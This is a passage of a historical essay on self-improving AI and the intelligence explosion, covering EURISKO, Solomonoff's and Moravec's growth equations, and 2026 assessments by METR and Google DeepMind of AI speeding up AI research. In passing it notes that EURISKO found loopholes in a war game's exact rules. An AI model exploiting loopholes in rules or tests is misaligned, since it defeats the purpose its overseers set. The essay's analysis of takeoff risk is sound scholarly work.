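Lenat did not continue with EURISKO for long. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), he and Brown wrote that the main obstacle to building large AI programs was getting knowledge into them, and that finding a suitable way to represent it was just as serious. EURISKO had both problems. Somebody had to type in the basic concepts of each new subject. People find new ideas partly through analogies with other things they know, but EURISKO knew almost nothing outside the subject it was given.

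In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter an enormous amount of common-sense knowledge by hand, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. He hoped that a program with enough knowledge could then learn the rest itself. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply knowledge to EURISKO. He worked on Cyc until he died in August 2023. His answer to a program that had stopped learning was close to Lighthill's view, but he expected people to have to supply the knowledge only once.

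For decades nobody could check what either program had done. Lenat had kept EURISKO's code private and said he no longer had a copy. *lets reimplement eurisko*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a comment that EURISKO had "essentially no followup". In November 2023 White_Flame, a programmer, searched for file names from the AM thesis and found them in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. Lenat's files, which a password had protected during his lifetime, included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller.

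Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, which gives instructions for running the program in a modern version of its original Lisp system, and White_Flame reports that the program needed "almost no changes". This leaves no doubt that EURISKO existed as a working program. It doesn't show that the program can repeat its famous results, which took more than a thousand hours and Lenat's attention every morning. The copy he used at Xerox, where he did much of the later work, may also be lost.

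### The bootstrap fallacy

AM and EURISKO became the standard examples for a pessimistic view of self-improvement. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, explains that many researchers regarded the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". They had seen one learning program after another stop improving at a disappointing level. *Models of Learning Systems*, a 1978 encyclopedia article, had already found that every AI learning program to date was strongly limited in generality.

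Hall also gives a theoretical argument for this view. Any program that learns quickly must favour some kinds of answer over others, since it can't consider them all. The stronger this bias, the faster the program learns in subjects that suit it, and the more likely it is to get stuck in others. AM's bias toward short Lisp definitions fits this pattern very well.

But Hall thinks the pessimists are wrong. Evolution also builds complicated things by search, and by their reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled organisms. Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways too, but the community includes people with different biases, and some of them eventually find the approach that works. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which could keep learning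 indefinitely.

These examples show that a search doesn't have to stall, but they are weak evidence for an explosion. Evolution took billions of years. Science has kept advancing, but the number of scientists and the amount of equipment have grown enormously, so each scientist may be finding less. Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined, because it would need many machines as capable as research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

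EURISKO's history also does not show that self-improvement always fades. To estimate EURISKO's gain ratio, Lenat would have needed to run it for a fixed time, add the heuristics it found, and run it again on problems of the same difficulty. He reported that it found 11 valuable heuristics in 500 hours of running on mathematics, but not whether the last hundred hours were more or less productive than the first hundred.

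Some signs suggest that the ratio was low. Lenat noted that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to do it. By the same reasoning, testing a heuristic for finding heuristics could mean testing a dozen heuristics on a dozen concepts each, or 144 concepts. Improvements at the higher levels would have to be very valuable to justify the effort. However, Lenat also ran a simulation of evolution in which animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly once EURISKO had learned which changes tended to go together. That was a large gain from one round of learning, but the gain from the next round was not measured.

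Lenat's pruning makes EURISKO's results harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues cite a 1987 objection by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that EURISKO depended on its user to judge its results and remove unproductive heuristics. Suppose it adds ten heuristics a night, of which four are useful and six waste time. After ten nights, it has 40 useful heuristics if someone deletes the bad ones every morning. Otherwise, it also has 60 bad ones and may be slower than when it started. EURISKO could delete some of its own failures, so the real difference was probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much. The program now runs again, so someone could find out by running it without human pruning.

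## What later singularity arguments kept and added

Around the time Lenat moved on from EURISKO in 1984, other writers were starting to give the intelligence explosion a name, dates and equations. The names they cite are a safer guide to influence than the many similarities between their work and that of von Neumann, Good or Minsky, because people often reach the same idea independently. They cite Good repeatedly but hardly mention Newell and Simon. Ray Solomonoff, who had the most to say about Newell and Simon, mentioned their failure to get GPS to improve itself.

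### How the singularity got its name

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, often because it becomes infinite. Stanislaw Ulam used the word in a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. The conversation was private, so there are no references to follow up, and Ulam did not connect the remark with von Neumann's self-reproducing machines.

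The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. He wrote in a short column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, and people could no more see past it than into the centre of a black hole. The column has no references, but his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, does. It quotes Good's argument and cites Ulam's tribute, though Vinge added that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The paper also cites Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but not Newell and Simon.

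Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer, a network of computers, a person closely linked to a computer, and a biologically improved person. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on how steadily hardware had improved. Simon and the Dartmouth group, by contrast, had thought the programs were the obstacle. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

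Vinge also saw no reason why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this by comparing it with evolution. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them on animals, and machines that tested ideas even faster might bring another change as large. The comparison suggests that a new kind of thinking can speed up invention, but not that each generation of machines would arrive sooner than the last. Vinge's main addition to Good's argument was the claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards.

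### Solomonoff's machine researchers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth project, tried to calculate how fast an intelligence explosion would be. He called GPS a first attempt at a general theory of AI, and wrote that Newell and Simon had not succeeded in getting it to improve its own methods. (The plan was never tested.) He added that Lenat had not been able to get EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself, though Lenat was optimistic. He also praised Simon's later work on programs that rediscover scientific laws. He didn't cite Good or Vinge.

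He expected that people would first need a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to 50 years. Machines that could do useful work on improving themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, might follow five or ten years later. A few years after that, a machine would match a person in several fields. About ten years later there would be 10,000 copies of it. Together they would roughly match the people advancing computer science, whom he put at several thousand at most.

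His equations begin at that last point. They use three quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, including machines. It starts at 1.
- *x* is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- *R* is the yearly budget for machine researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

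The first equation, dc/dt = Rx, means that a fixed budget buys more machine researchers each year as computing gets cheaper. The second, (1/x) dx/dt = Ac, makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173 so that a community of size 1 would halve the price of computing every four years, the rate people were then achieving, and a community of size 2 would halve it every two years.

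The two equations combine into one. The second gives dx/dt = Acx, and the first lets us replace *x* on the right with (dc/dt)/R. Adding up the changes from the start gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1), and putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once *c* is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square and reaches infinity after a finite time. Solomonoff calculated this time as 4.62 years if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. An exact solution makes each time about a tenth of a year shorter. A budget 100 times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times longer.

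He thought 0.1 was realistic. Hardware to match a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring this down to about $100 million, and a budget of $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of the machines. Solving the equation for this budget shows how late the explosion comes:

| Size of the community | Years after the start |
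|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10.9 |
| Infinite | 11.0 |

By the time the community is 100 times its original size, a dollar must buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start. Most of that improvement, a factor of about 100, must come in the final year or so. Solomonoff knew that infinity was a sign that the equations had broken down. He pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. Expecting more such discoveries, he wrote, was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

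Research also never gets harder in the model. Twice as many researchers improve computing twice as fast, however good it already is. Solomonoff therefore assumed the returns premise, as Good had, but he wrote it as an equation, so others could change it and see what happened.

After finishing the paper, he thought the hardware for a human-level machine might cost three to ten times more than he had estimated. But he also thought one large machine might do far more science than the same computing power divided among separate researchers, because its parts could share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other.

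Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear bombs and computers arriving in one year instead of over a century. Forty years later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) described the similar prospect of a century of technological progress in a few years.

### Why growth can reach infinity

A simpler equation shows where the infinity comes from. Let *C* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that dC/dt = kC². One factor of *C* reflects the fact that more capable systems do more research, and the other that a 1 per cent improvement adds more to a more capable system.

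Dividing both sides by C² gives (1/C²) dC/dt = k. The left side is the rate at which 1/C is falling, so 1/C falls by the same amount, *k*, every year. If *C* starts at C₀, then after *t* years:

1/C = 1/C₀ − kt, or C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t)

When *t* reaches 1/(kC₀), 1/C has fallen to zero and *C* is infinite. If *C* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1, this takes ten years. Capability doubles in the first five years, again in the next two and a half, and again in the next year and a quarter.

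Now suppose that research gets harder as capability rises, so that progress is divided by some power of *C*. This lowers the exponent in the equation from 2:

| Growth proportional to | C after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| C² | 2.0 | infinite | |
| C to the power 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | infinite |
| C | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Square root of C | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

With mildly diminishing returns, capability still becomes infinite, but later. If the exponent falls to 1, capability grows exponentially, like compound interest at a fixed rate, and never becomes infinite. Below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The four cases are hard to tell apart after five years, which is half the time the first case takes to reach infinity.

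Economists divide the exponent into parts. One part measures how much extra researchers help, since two people may duplicate each other's work. Another measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the version Ord discusses, which holds computing power constant, growth reaches infinity only if the first part is larger than the second. Ord also notes that these models usually measure efficiency, so they describe a "labour explosion" in which the same hardware runs more and more AI researchers of a given ability. Good predicted more intelligent machines, which is harder to model because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence.

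### Moravec and the length of a generation

Moravec took up Vinge's idea in two short papers, "Simple equations for Vinge's technological singularity" (1999) and a sequel in 2003. Ord calls the result an improved version of Solomonoff's model. He is describing the mathematics, however, and Vinge is the only one named in the titles. The equations are about speed and don't draw on Newell and Simon's work on heuristics.

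Moravec found that computers don't need to improve exponentially to produce a singularity. Suppose each generation of machines designs the next, and the first takes a year to do it. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the generations take a year, half a year, then a third of a year. The total grows slowly but without limit, and 1,000 generations take about seven and a half years. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number (four times as fast, nine times, sixteen times), infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months.

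Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, didn't think capability would become infinite. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he preferred a formula in which capability, *C*, grows at a rate proportional to *C* multiplied by its logarithm. The number of digits in *C* then grows exponentially, but *C* stays finite at every date.

Ord thinks growth of this general kind is much more likely than a true singularity, because each round of improvement must take some minimum time. An AI can rewrite the software that runs around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system and soon runs out of room for improvement. Better training methods take months to try out, and a new kind of machine for making chips can take decades. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally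 level off.

### Recursive self-improvement

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Yudkowsky was interested in a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits him with distinguishing a system getting better at improving from one getting better at its tasks, and places him in a line of thinkers that begins with Good.

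Yudkowsky's seed AI closely resembles the program Minsky described in 1966, which had a model of itself, and Newell, Shaw and Simon's plan for GPS. But the resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from them. In other writing from the same year, he used EURISKO as his example of an earlier program. He also turned Good's brief condition about docility into the design problem of giving a machine aims that would survive its own changes to itself.

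Few present-day systems meet Yudkowsky's definition. Zhang and colleagues find that most attempts to make language models improve by themselves stop producing gains after a few rounds. A model that revises its own answers without outside feedback often fails to correct its mistakes and can make the answers worse. Some of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of 2026. Liu, Feng and colleagues add in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) that a system can keep producing better agents while its method for improving them stays fixed. These studies mostly concern programs that work alone, but the strongest evidence of feedback now comes from companies where people and AI systems do research together.

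### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the study for free.

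The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one. METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

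METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, progress had sped up to 1.9 times the old rate, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

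Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, unlike deciding which experiment is worth running.

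The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure. These methods are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

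Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has now crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition matters because a company that doubled its speed and stayed there would do two years' work in one, which could be dangerous but would not be an explosion. The returns premise requires the speed to keep rising, and METR has measured only one change of speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This mildly supports the premise, but in the table above, even the case with the strongest diminishing returns looks much like the others at first.

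### Google's different answer

A month earlier, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reached a different conclusion about itself. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in its recent progress. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains the term as AI systems contributing to later versions of themselves. On that loose definition, the remark doesn't have to contradict the October report, because AI could be helping a great deal with coding while experiments and human decisions still set the overall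 pace. The laboratory's situation may also have changed in the weeks between.

METR and Google could also both be right, because METR studied Anthropic and Google studied itself. METR's staff were outsiders who depended on Anthropic for their data. The two reports support the weak form of the threshold premise, since AI does some of the research and development at both companies, but they disagree about how much the feedback speeds up the whole process.

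### Can AI do research without people?

AI could write nearly all the code and still depend on people for the ideas. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that tested this. Researchers took questions from unpublished conference submissions and gave them to AI models without the papers. The models had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded their work.

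The models could do the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They kept using approaches that were clearly failing and made poor use of feedback. The researchers concluded that an agent can't use hill-climbing to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would answer the question, or when to give up and start again. Good's machine would need to make all of these decisions to design a better machine, so the study is more relevant to his argument than the amount of code that AI writes.

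Salvaggio's explanation is that recent models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. In a common training method, the model tries many problems in mathematics or programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works well for code but less well for choosing a research question, because nobody has an automatic test for a good one. Salvaggio also worries that many copies of the same model will settle on the same ideas, whereas a community of people would try different ones.

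EURISKO had both problems. It found loopholes in a war game with exact rules, but it needed Lenat to judge its heuristics every morning. The difficulty may not be permanent, though. If AI systems can run and measure enough experiments, some questions about AI research become checkable too, such as whether a training method produces a better model. These checks can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, so the outside limits apply here as well.

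### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning that AI systems able to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among them. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. They thought an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that a single company might then run an AI workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers.

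This is Solomonoff's idea of buying researchers by the thousand, on a larger scale. How much such a workforce could do depends on how much the extra researchers contribute. Suppose a company goes from 1,000 researchers to a million. If the rate of progress is proportional to their number, progress becomes 1,000 times as fast. If it is proportional to the square root of their number, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same computers, progress becomes about 32 times as fast. Even then, the company would at first do about three decades of work in a year, but the smaller speedup would offset less of the slowdown if each new idea were harder to find.

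The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam had put the sceptical case in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014). He argued that the difficulty of designing a mind may rise faster than the designer's intelligence, in which case each round of improvement would bring a smaller gain. He also pointed out that companies such as Intel already used thousands of engineers and powerful computers to design better computers, and this had not produced runaway progress. This second argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Intel's computers followed its engineers' instructions and couldn't take over their work, so the number of people limited the process. Hinton and the others expect AI to remove that limit, though Naam's first argument doesn't depend on it.

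The two sides could go on disagreeing for some time after an explosion had begun. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards a singularity, because that depends on how the process behaves later. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would look alarming but would not necessarily lead to a singularity. Hinton and the others fear that clear evidence may come too late to act on, so they want governments to prepare now. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long each round of training takes, since growth towards a singularity would need that time to keep shrinking.
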